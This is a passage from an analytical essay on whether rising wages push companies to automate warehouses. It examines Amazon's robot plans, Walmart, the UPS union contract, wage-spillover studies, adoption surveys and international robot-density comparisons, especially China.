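If the 30 cents is entirely a labour saving, it equals 36 seconds of work at Amazon's 2025 labour cost of about $30 an hour. At $27 an hour, the same 36 seconds would be worth 27 cents. Higher pay therefore increases the savings, but the plan didn't depend on the latest raises. By late 2024 the robotics team had cut the plan's cost to less than $10 billion and expected it to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. If that is the saving before subtracting the plan's cost, the plan would still have paid for itself by the end of 2027 with labour about a fifth cheaper, and the robots would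 keep working after that.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Its spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, attributed them to "just one team" and said Amazon was hiring 250,000 people for the holidays. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, told Weise that the company had long spent its savings from automation on new jobs, such as those at delivery depots in rural areas. In these replies, Amazon did not dispute the forecasts for particular buildings, although it said that staff numbers at one of them could still change.

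### Shreveport and the buildings after it

Amazon opened its most automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in October 2024. It was the first to combine eight kinds of robot. *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that the company expected such automation to speed up order processing by 25% and cut the cost of serving customers by 25%.

According to Weise's documents, Shreveport needed a quarter fewer workers in its first year than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected it to need about half as many in 2026, once more robots had arrived. For the same number of orders, a quarter fewer workers means a third more output per worker, and half as many means twice the output per worker. Shreveport had about 2,000 employees, so without automation it would have needed roughly 670 more in the first year.

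Amazon planned to copy the design in about 40 buildings by the end of 2027. It also planned to refit older ones, including a warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, with about 4,000 workers. An internal analysis projected that the refitted warehouse would process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, which would be up to 57% more items per worker.

The refit is a useful case because the building already had staff, a steady flow of orders and robots suited to an earlier design. Amazon might put robots in a new warehouse simply because it needed more space and chose its latest layout, but refitting a working warehouse makes sense only if the savings justify the cost and disruption. However, these are forecasts, and Amazon dropped its Blue Jay robot within months of announcing it, so a published plan may not lead to a working machine.

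### Project Tetromino

Amazon's delivery stations still rely mostly on people to sort parcels, bag them and line them up for drivers. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an August 2026 Business Insider report on Project Tetromino, an internal plan to automate these stations. The technology might come from Boxbot, a Californian start-up whose conveyors and storage trays put parcels in order for loading a van.

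Amazon would spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028 and about $85 million on each of five more in 2029, then build ten others in 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026). The new stations would process parcels about 2.5 times as fast as the current design.

Under the assumptions used earlier for a large goods-to-person system (a seven-year life, 10% interest and annual upkeep of 10% of the price), an $85 million station would cost about $26 million a year. At $32 an hour, it would have to replace about 400 full-time workers to cover that cost, which is a lot for a delivery station. The actual number is probably lower, because some of the $85 million may pay for a building that lasts much longer than seven years, and one fast station might do the work of two slow ones.

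Amazon responded more firmly than it had to The New York Times. Its spokesperson Brad Glasser told GeekWire that the details were "inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans", and called the project one of many early-stage ideas. The dates and costs therefore deserve little weight. The current state of the stations is better evidence. Amazon has raised pay for workers there, along with everyone else's, for years, and most of the work is still manual.

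### Whether other employers had to follow

When a big employer raises pay, nearby companies may have to match it to keep their workers. Amazon's $15 minimum wage could therefore have made robots more attractive at many other companies' warehouses.

*Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues, 2021), a widely reported study of millions of online job advertisements, found that low-paying employers often raised their offers to match pay floors at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco. The researchers later discovered that this result came from mean reversion, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by a more typical one, and the effect disappeared when they corrected for it. An employer with only a few advertisements may appear to pay badly one month by chance and normally the next. If that happens around the time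 Amazon raises pay, Amazon appears to have caused the increase.

In *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, Derenoncourt and Weil (2024) used payroll records for about 18 million hourly workers to study 20 pay floors at five large retailers. They compared areas where the floor required a big raise with areas where most staff already earned that much. The $15 floors raised the retailers' average hourly pay by about 10%, and departures to other companies fell by up to 13%. Employment at the retailers rose by 4.6% because fewer people left.

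Pay at other employers did not measurably change in the six months after a retailer set a new pay floor, even at companies that often exchanged workers with that retailer. *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt and Weil, 2025), the published version, describes the effects on other employers as small and often negligible. In the 2024 version, Derenoncourt and Weil suggest that because fewer people left the retailers, other companies hired fewer of them but found enough recruits elsewhere at about the same pay.

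The companies in the data are anonymous, so the study has no separate estimate for Amazon, and most of the jobs it covers were probably in shops. It also doesn't rule out slower effects across the country. Derenoncourt and Weil compared the many pay announcements of 2021 and 2022 to an arms race for workers. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Amazon's 2018 raise alone gave other warehouses much more reason to buy robots. It also sets Amazon's raise apart from an increase in the legal minimum wage, which affects every employer in an area at once.

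### Walmart pays more than Amazon

Walmart's warehouse and other supply-network workers earn $27.50 an hour on average and start at an average of $24.75, according to ABC News. That average is about 15% higher than Amazon's, although the two companies may not count the same jobs. If automation depended only on pay, Walmart should be ahead of Amazon in automating.

Walmart later automated heavily. In 2022 it agreed with the robot maker Symbotic to install automated systems in all 42 of its regional distribution centres, which send goods to shops. These systems store cases of goods and stack them on pallets in the order a shop will unload them. In April 2023 Walmart forecast that by early 2026 automated centres would supply about 65% of its shops, and that its average cost per unit could fall by about 20%.

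The two companies' machines do different work, so counting them would not show which company has automated more. A shop needs whole cases of shampoo, which are sturdy and mostly rectangular, while an online customer wants one bottle. Walmart could therefore automate the handling of cases without solving the problem of picking single items, which held back Amazon's robotic arms.

Walmart's store workers start at $14 an hour, far less than its warehouse workers, and the company has automated its warehouses much more than shelf-stacking in its stores. This fits the view that low pay slows automation, but it also fits the view that firms automate where the technology is ready, because a robot can work more easily in a warehouse closed to the public than in a store full of customers.

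Walmart also said in 2023 that automation would create jobs with less physical work and higher pay, and that it expected to keep or increase its number of employees. If the new jobs do pay more, some of Walmart's high warehouse pay could result from automation. It could also reflect night shifts, heavy lifting and competition from Amazon.

### UPS raised pay first

UPS comes closer to a test, because a union contract set the date and size of the raise. In August 2023, Teamsters members approved a five-year agreement covering about 340,000 UPS workers. Existing staff got a raise of $2.75 an hour immediately, which will grow to a total of $7.50 by the end of the contract, and the lowest part-time rate rose to $21. Part-timers do much of the loading and sorting inside UPS buildings, so the contract raised the cost of work that machines can do.

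In March 2024, UPS presented a plan to close about 200 buildings over five years and send more of its parcels through automated ones. It cut about 48,000 jobs in 2025, including 14,000 that were mostly in management, and ended daily operations at 93 buildings in the first nine months of that year.

This order of events fits the view that higher pay brings automation forward. Suppose a UPS sorter's full labour cost was $30 an hour before the contract. Adding $7.50 raises it by 25%. By the earlier formula, that would bring an automation purchase forward by about 2.8 years if break-even costs were falling by 8% a year. The true effect would be smaller, since UPS would have had to raise pay somewhat even without a new contract.

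UPS's business changed at the same time. In January 2025 it agreed with Amazon, its largest customer, to cut the number of Amazon parcels it carried by more than half by the second half of 2026, which would reduce the number of buildings it needed even without further automation. UPS had also opened highly automated sorting hubs before 2023, and FedEx, whose parcel sorters are not unionized, was merging and closing buildings in the same years. The contract probably strengthened UPS's reasons to automate, but attributing all the job cuts to it would greatly overstate its effect.

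### Four explanations for Amazon

Higher pay may have prompted Amazon to buy robots, or robots may have made its workers more productive and so raised their pay. A shortage of workers could have caused both. Pay could also have risen because of politicians and unions while robots spread for unrelated reasons. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Timing | Differences between sites | Mix of jobs |
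|---|---|---|---|
| Pay prompted robots | Robots speed up after raises | More robots where pay rose most | Fewer jobs in tasks that robots can do |
| Robots raised pay | Raises follow robots | Higher pay at robotic sites | More technicians and other skilled staff |
| Workers were scarce | Both speed up when hiring is hard | More robots and higher pay where applicants are few | Robots go first to the jobs that are hardest to fill |
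| Outside pressure raised pay | Raises follow campaigns, union votes and strikes | Similar raises at robotic and manual sites | No particular change |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. If outside pressure raised Amazon's pay, for example, the higher pay could then have led the company to buy more robots.

### Timing

Amazon bought Kiva long before it set the $15 floor, so the floor can't explain why Amazon began to automate. It could explain why Amazon continued, but the robot counts are too far apart in time to show whether installations sped up after any particular raise. Amazon has also raised pay almost every year, so nearly any change in its robot fleet would have followed a raise.

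Outside pressure explains the 2018 raise fairly well. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill aimed at Amazon's low pay a month earlier, and Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, said, "We listened to our critics". Bloomberg's *Bezos Blinks and Raises Amazon's Minimum Wage in U.S., U.K* attributed the decision to political pressure and a tightening labour market. Union activity also preceded several later raises. Amazon announced a raise in April 2021, less than three weeks after winning a union vote at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, and raised pay again in September 2022 as it faced more votes. The Teamsters struck at seven Amazon sites in December 2024, nine months before another raise.

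It is easy to link Amazon's raises to union activity because the company reviews pay every year and unions have campaigned there almost continuously since 2020. The 2021 raise is the most informative because Amazon moved it from autumn to spring. Amazon had just won the Bessemer vote, which eased the immediate threat from the union, but warehouses everywhere were struggling to hire. A shortage of workers is therefore the more likely reason for the earlier date.

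A shortage of workers explains the later years less well. Amazon called its 2024 raise its biggest ever investment in front-line staff, but job openings in transport, warehousing and utilities were much rarer then than in 2022. The robot plans also grew after the shortage eased. According to Weise, the plans became more pressing after the pandemic hiring spree, and in March 2024 directors urged executives to do more with less. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, told her that Amazon's focus had shifted from growth to efficiency over the previous three years.

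The size of Amazon's payroll seems to have mattered as well as the hourly rate. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, its workforce doubled to about 1.6 million people. A robot design that saves a fixed share of warehouse labour was therefore worth about twice as much to the company at the end of that period as at the start, even at the same wage. No realistic pay rise could have had such a large effect in two years.

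### Differences between sites

Local pay does not easily explain why Amazon put its most advanced robots in Shreveport, Louisiana, first. Louisiana has no minimum wage above the federal $7.25, and regular workers at the Shreveport warehouse started at $19.50 in October 2025, only 50 cents above the company's minimum. Amazon's forecasters had expected the worst worker shortages elsewhere, around Phoenix and in California's Inland Empire. The next building with the same design was in Virginia Beach, Virginia.

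Where a new design goes first depends on many things besides wages, such as which sites were under construction when the robots were ready. Refits of existing buildings would be better evidence, because Amazon can choose among hundreds of them. The refit at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, is in another state where the minimum wage for employers covered by federal law is only $7.25 an hour. One refit can't establish a pattern, but this one doesn't support the idea that Amazon automates its highest-paying sites first.

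Regular staff at Shreveport started at close to the company's minimum pay, which also counts against the idea that robots raised everyone's pay. If workers shared directly in the productivity of their own building, these staff should have started well above the minimum. Their starting pay is what one would expect if the local job market and company policy set it.

### The mix of jobs

Shreveport had more than 160 robot technicians, about 8% of its staff. They earned at least $24.45 an hour, 25% more than the starting rate for regular workers. If everyone earned the lowest rate for their job, the better-paid technician jobs would raise average pay at the site by about 40 cents an hour, less than half as much as a single $1 raise. Futurism cited a site with a smaller share, about 100 robot-related jobs among 2,500 workers.

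Amazon told The Wall Street Journal that it had trained more than 700,000 workers worldwide for jobs that involve working with robots, according to Shibu. That total probably includes a lot of short training, since only about 5,000 people completed or entered Amazon's apprenticeship in mechatronics (maintaining automated machinery) between 2019 and late 2025.

The Amazon warehouse in Wilmington, Delaware, had about 6,000 robots and 4,500 people at work at any given time. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* reports that about two dozen robotic arms sort parcels there. Robots handle about 80% of the sorting on average, and people staff the manual stations mainly when the arms reach their limit in busy seasons. The site's manager said that workers who used to lift parcels now keep the robots running and check quality. One would expect the same change whether high pay, scarce workers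 or better robots had led Amazon to install the machines.

Robots can also make ordinary workers more valuable to an employer. If one absent person leaves expensive machinery idle, paying extra for reliable staff makes sense. Derenoncourt and Weil cite research on Ford, which introduced its $5 day in 1914, soon after adopting a moving assembly line. Fewer workers quit and productivity rose.

At Amazon, robots may instead have held pay down. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by Human Progress, reported that automation had eased the pressure on the company to deal with its heavy staff turnover. If machines can replace workers who leave, a company has less reason to raise pay to keep them.

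Amazon expected robots to save it $12.6 billion over three years, an average of $4.2 billion a year. That would pay for a raise of about $2.80 an hour, at the 2026 cost of $1.5 billion for each extra dollar of hourly pay. But the savings alone don't give Amazon a reason to raise pay, because it could also use the money to lower prices, build more depots or increase its profits.

Amazon probably automated mainly because it was growing fast and had a very large payroll. It seems to have raised pay because of outside pressure in 2018 and competition for workers afterward. Higher pay then made each new robot somewhat more valuable. Robots probably raised pay only a little, mostly for technicians.

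### Why Amazon can't settle the question

A company-wide wage floor leaves few pay differences to compare. Suppose Amazon had paid $13 an hour at one warehouse and $15 at another before November 2018. By the earlier formula, with break-even costs falling by 8% a year and other labour costs proportional to pay, the first would have received robots about 1.8 years after the second. With a $15 floor, both should get them at the same time. Researchers comparing the two warehouses would then find no link between pay and robots, even though pay had determined the date at both.

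In 2024, more than 75% of Amazon's orders came from buildings with robots, while its delivery stations stayed mostly manual. Both kinds of building had the same company-wide minimum pay, so that minimum can't explain why only one kind has many robots. The difference comes from the work, the size of the building and which machines Amazon had ready. Comparing the two kinds therefore doesn't show whether Amazon would have fewer robots overall if it paid less.

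Amazon also develops its robots centrally. If higher pay in California led it to design a new machine, the first one might go to Louisiana because a suitable building was opening there. The effect of California's higher pay would then appear in Louisiana.

Derenoncourt and Weil's method could avoid some of this problem. The $15 floor raised pay a lot in some areas and hardly at all in others, so researchers could compare otherwise similar warehouses and check whether Amazon installed robots sooner where the floor raised pay most. They would need each site's pay before November 2018 and the date it got robots. Amazon publishes neither, and declined to tell WHYY what its robots cost to buy and maintain.

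## Which warehouses and which countries automate

Amazon accounted for 38% of US spending on warehouse automation in 2021, according to an Interact Analysis estimate cited by ITIF. Among other operators, warehouses that pay similar wages differ widely in how much they automate, because a robot's value also depends on the goods, the building and the operator's contracts.

### Orders, goods and buildings

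Gutelius and Theodore expected the first buyers to be major retailers whose sites run several shifts, employ hundreds or thousands of people and carry as many as a million different products. Running more shifts spreads a robot's price over more hours of work. Mobile robotic carts also need a lot of orders, with the products far enough apart that the carts don't crowd around the same shelves.

The type of goods a warehouse handles can prevent it from using robots. One warehouse manager could not find a machine to handle plaster of Paris, jackhammer bits, steel garbage cans, saw blades and large buckets of paint. Gap, by contrast, was already using robotic arms for online clothing orders in 2019, because its products reached the arm in standard packages. But a manager at another retailer pointed out that expensive dresses have to reach the customer without wrinkles, which a gripper may cause.

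Many warehouses were also built before the machines existed. The real estate firm CBRE reported in 2022 that the average US warehouse was 43 years old and that only 6% were less than 10 years old. ITIF thinks this is a major reason for slow adoption, since refitting an old building is expensive and may halt work for a time. But the average may exaggerate the problem if it counts every building equally, because a small old depot would then count as much as a huge new warehouse that handles far more goods.

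High rents encourage automation that saves space. Average US rent for industrial space rose from $7.30 to $9.75 per square foot in the three years to late 2022, according to *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption*. Suppose a dense storage system frees 50,000 square feet and replaces 40,000 hours of work a year. The rise in rent adds $122,500 a year to the system's value, as much as a $3.06 increase in hourly labour cost would. The operator gains this only if it can use the freed space or stop renting it. Rent and pay tend to be high in the same cities, so a simple comparison of places could mistake the effect of rent for an effect of pay.

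### How a short contract blocks a good robot

Third-party logistics firms often don't know whether they will keep a client long enough for a robot to pay for itself. Gutelius and Theodore reported in 2019 that contracts usually lasted three to five years, and in later interviews they found many that lasted three years or less. Clients often invite rival bids when a contract ends, even if they don't plan to switch.

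Suppose an operator with a full labour cost of $21.88 an hour is considering the $250,000 robot from the earlier example. The robot would save about $62,500 a year after upkeep, so it would pay back in four years and be profitable over its seven-year life. But if the client leaves after three years, the robot will have saved only $187,500, and the operator will lose $62,500, before counting interest, unless it can sell the robot or use it for another client.

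With 10% interest and no resale value, the break-even labour cost depends heavily on how long the operator can use the robot:

| Years of use | Break-even labour cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 3 | $31.38 |
| 4 | $25.97 |
| 5 | $22.74 |
| 7 | $19.09 |

A 10% pay rise would take this operator's labour cost to $24.06. That would justify the robot under a five-year contract but fall far short under a three-year one. The operator could instead buy the robot in the hope that the client renews. If the contract will either end after three years or run for seven, buying makes sense only when the chance of renewal is above about 64%.

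Even a long contract may not help, because many let either side leave with 30 days' notice. Some operators therefore make clients liable for the equipment if they leave early. Clients can also buy the machines themselves and hire a logistics firm to run them. One of Gutelius and Theodore's interviewees said that every fully automated warehouse they had visited belonged to the client.

Contracts can also create a misleading link between pay and automation. In *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption*, large companies that ran their own warehouses were the most likely to automate, and they could also afford better pay. Small operators serving many clients were the least likely to automate, and they relied more on temporary workers.

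### What firms say holds them back

The Census Bureau, working with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, asked firms in all industries what had limited their use of robots from 2016 to 2018. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, analysed the answers. Firms could choose more than one:

| Answer about robots | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
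|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to this business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |
| Lacked access to capital | 1% | 7% |
| Nothing limited adoption | 41% | 64% |

Firms without robots rarely blamed cost, but this may not count against the view that cheap labour holds automation back, because the list of answers did not include cheap labour. A manager whose workers cost less than a robot might have chosen "too expensive", "not applicable" or "nothing". The low figure for capital is also hard to interpret, because a firm that sees no use for robots has no reason to seek a loan to buy them. Among firms that had bought robots, 7% said a lack of capital limited them.

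The robot counts in these surveys exclude a lot of warehouse equipment. The Census Bureau classifies automatic storage and retrieval systems as "dedicated equipment", which 19.6% of firms used, while 2.0% used robots.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that firms using advanced technologies had paid higher wages in 2015 than other firms of similar size and age in the same industry. This fits the idea that high pay encourages automation. But some of the firms may have automated before 2015, which could have raised their average pay by replacing some low-paid jobs with machines.

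Large firms were more likely to say they wanted robots to save labour. About 40% of robot users gave this reason, but those firms employed 66% of all robot users' workers. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) warns that firms may be reluctant to report job cuts even in a confidential survey. In the bureau's next such survey, covering 2022, businesses mostly reported that new technology had not changed their number of workers.

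Manufacturers gave similar answers about obstacles in a 2023 survey for the National Science Foundation. ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025) reports that 55% considered robots not applicable, 21% didn't know, 14% considered them applicable but had none, and 8.3% used them. So about 37% of the firms that saw a use for robots had some. ITIF suspects that many of the firms that didn't see a use are wrong, and blames investors who reward companies for owning few assets. The survey doesn't show whether managers had studied robots and rejected them or had never looked.

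The newest industry survey is the 2026 annual report by the consultancy Deloitte and MHI, a trade body for makers of warehouse equipment. According to Food Logistics' *AI Deemed Most Disruptive Technology in Supply Chain*, 56% of the supply-chain leaders surveyed were increasing their technology investment, 52% planned to spend more than $1 million, and 90% of organisations had trouble finding skilled workers. The investment figures cover software as well as machines, and MHI's members benefit if companies believe they need both.

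Trade surveys are also an unreliable measure of change. Peerless Media, which publishes logistics magazines, asked its readers about their equipment in 2021 and 2022. The share with a machine for stacking pallets fell from 19% to 13%, and the share with a robotic arm from 12% to 10%, even though warehouse pay was rising and workers were hard to find. Firms rarely scrap such machines after a year, so the shares probably fell because different readers answered.

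### Predicting a country's robots from its wages

Comparing countries gives a much wider range of pay than comparing American warehouses, but the data come mainly from factories. Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, used manufacturing pay in *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018) to predict how many robots each of 27 countries should have.

Atkinson first calculated the payback period of a $250,000 robot system in each country. The system ran two shifts a day and replaced two operators on each, although the factory kept 10% of the labour to run it. He then compared each country's payback period and robot numbers with the averages:

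$$\frac{\text{actual robots}}{\text{expected robots}} = \frac{D}{85}\times\frac{T}{\bar T}$$

Here *D* is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 85 is the world average for 2017, *T* is the country's payback period and *T̄* is the average payback period. South Korea had 710 robots per 10,000 workers and a payback period of 15 months, 0.41 times the average, so it had about 3.4 times as many robots as the formula predicted.

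Doubling pay halves the payback period, so the formula predicts twice as many robots. Atkinson assumed this elasticity of 1 between pay and robot use instead of estimating it from the data, and the predictions were often far off. Thailand had 159% more robots than expected, while Switzerland had 84% fewer and the United States 49% fewer. India had only 3 robots per 10,000 workers, about a third of the roughly 9 that the formula predicted from its low pay.

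China later moved far ahead of the prediction. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?* (2024) put China at 12.5 times its expected number of robots in 2022 and the United States at 70% of its expected number. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) put China at 8 times its expected number in 2021. China's robots per worker rose by only 22% between those two years, so more than half of the increase from 8 to 12.5 must have come from other numbers in the formula, such as the wage data.

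### The missing Chinese workers

The Chinese figures also rested on a serious undercount of workers. The International Federation of Robotics, which collects the data, had reported 470 robots per 10,000 Chinese manufacturing workers for 2023. The blogger ameliakmichael calculated in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that this implied a workforce of about 37 million, close to an official count that left out private and rural companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, which would reduce the robot density to 167 per 10,000.

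The federation revised its method in April 2026 and now puts China at 166 for 2024, well below the United States at 307. If the 2022 figure was too high by the same proportion, ITIF's 12.5 falls to about 4.4. The exact number would differ somewhat because counting more Chinese workers also lowers the world average.

The United States has about 1.85 times as many robots per worker as China, so China still uses more robots relative to pay as long as an American factory worker costs more than about 1.85 times as much as a Chinese one. How surprising this is depends on the assumed elasticity, meaning how strongly robot use responds to pay. If American workers cost six times as much, the United States should have six times as many robots per worker with an elasticity of 1, but only about 2.4 times as many with an elasticity of 0.5, which isn't far from the actual 1.85. A weaker effect of pay could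 therefore explain much of the gap between the sixfold prediction and the actual ratio without any special Chinese policy.

### Subsidies, cheap robots and the mix of industries

ITIF credits the Chinese government, which set national goals for robot use and paid firms to meet them. The size of the subsidies is very uncertain. Guangdong province announced about $135 billion to help firms replace workers with machines, and Anhui about $86 billion for industrial upgrading, but the Boston Consulting Group estimated subsidies at around $6 billion. ITIF thinks some companies may have exaggerated their robot numbers to collect the money.

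The effects of subsidies and pay are hard to separate. SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a research summary from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, attributes automation there to government policy, a labour shortage, rising wages and the wish to keep industry in the country. If officials subsidised robots because labour was becoming expensive, pay was partly responsible for the policy. The study that compared neighbouring Chinese cities is better evidence on pay because firms on both sides of a provincial border faced the same national policies.

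Chinese robots are also about 30% cheaper than European and Japanese ones, according to an academic whom ITIF quotes. A 30% discount on the $250,000 robot would cut its break-even labour cost from $19.09 to $15.24, which is useful but small beside a sixfold difference in pay. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* shows that Chinese makers supplied only 30% of the country's new industrial robots in 2020 and 57% in 2024, yet ITIF had already found China well ahead of its prediction in 2017.

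The mix of industries probably matters more than ITIF acknowledges. Carmakers buy 30% to 60% of a typical country's robots, and China now has the world's largest car industry. The global electronics industry also installs 64% of its new robots there. Atkinson objected in 2018 that several countries with large car industries, including the United States and Germany, still had fewer robots than expected. His objection shows that carmaking can't be the whole explanation, but a fair test would compare robot use in car factories across countries.

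### Warehouses in China, India and elsewhere

The factory figures leave out warehouse robots, and no comparable country-by-country count of those exists. ITIF cites an estimate by M14 Intelligence, an Indian research firm, that more than 80% of warehouses worldwide have no automation. Individual sites are more informative, though companies mostly publicise their most automated ones. These sites can show that robots are worth using at a given wage, but not how many more robots a country would have if wages were higher.

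JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, has installed the same automatic packing machines as Amazon and Walmart. In 2018 it showed reporters a Shanghai warehouse that could process about 200,000 orders a day with four workers, who all looked after the machines. Cainiao, the logistics arm of Alibaba, opened a warehouse in Wuxi that year with about 700 mobile robots.

High order volume can make automation worthwhile at sites like these despite low pay. The $5 million goods-to-person system from the earlier example has to replace about 32 workers if each costs $24 an hour. At $6 an hour it has to replace about 127, or 89 if the system and its upkeep are 30% cheaper. A large Chinese site can replace that many workers, while a small American one may not be able to replace 32.

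Robot prices may matter more in Chinese warehouses than in Chinese factories. Experts ITIF interviewed considered Chinese firms such as Geek+ and Hai Robotics innovative in machines that move goods. One expert thought Chinese mobile robots were much cheaper than Western ones, though not yet as good. Policy explains automation less convincingly in warehouses than in factories, since the subsidies ITIF describes were mainly for manufacturers.

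In Japan, a shortage of workers is a more likely explanation for automation than wage levels. Fast Retailing, which owns the clothing chain Uniqlo, had struggled to find enough workers, and in 2018 it automated a Tokyo warehouse and cut the staff there by about 90%. Folded clothes in standard packages are also among the easier products for machines to handle. In South Korea, the online retailer Coupang uses robots that bring goods to workers at its centre in Daegu, but it still employs tens of thousands of people to handle goods, even though the country's factories have the most robots per worker in the world.

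The British online grocer Ocado uses robots that run along a grid and bring crates of food to pickers. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, built warehouses around the same system, but announced in November 2025 that it would close three of them because they had not met its financial expectations. American warehouse pay is generally higher than British pay, so if only pay mattered, the system should have done better in the United States. An automated grocery warehouse also needs a steady flow of orders from customers who live close together, and higher wages don't make up for a lack of orders.

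India's rapid-delivery companies, such as Blinkit and Zepto, promise groceries in about ten minutes from small local stores where people pick the orders by hand. The size of the stores probably explains this more than low pay does. The shelves are only a few steps apart, so a robot that eliminates walking would save little time. Gorillas and Getir also had people pick orders by hand in similar stores in Berlin and London, where pay is many times higher. Indian companies may well automate when they handle enough parcels in one place. Flipkart, an online retailer, began using about 100 small robots to sort parcels in Bengaluru in 2019.
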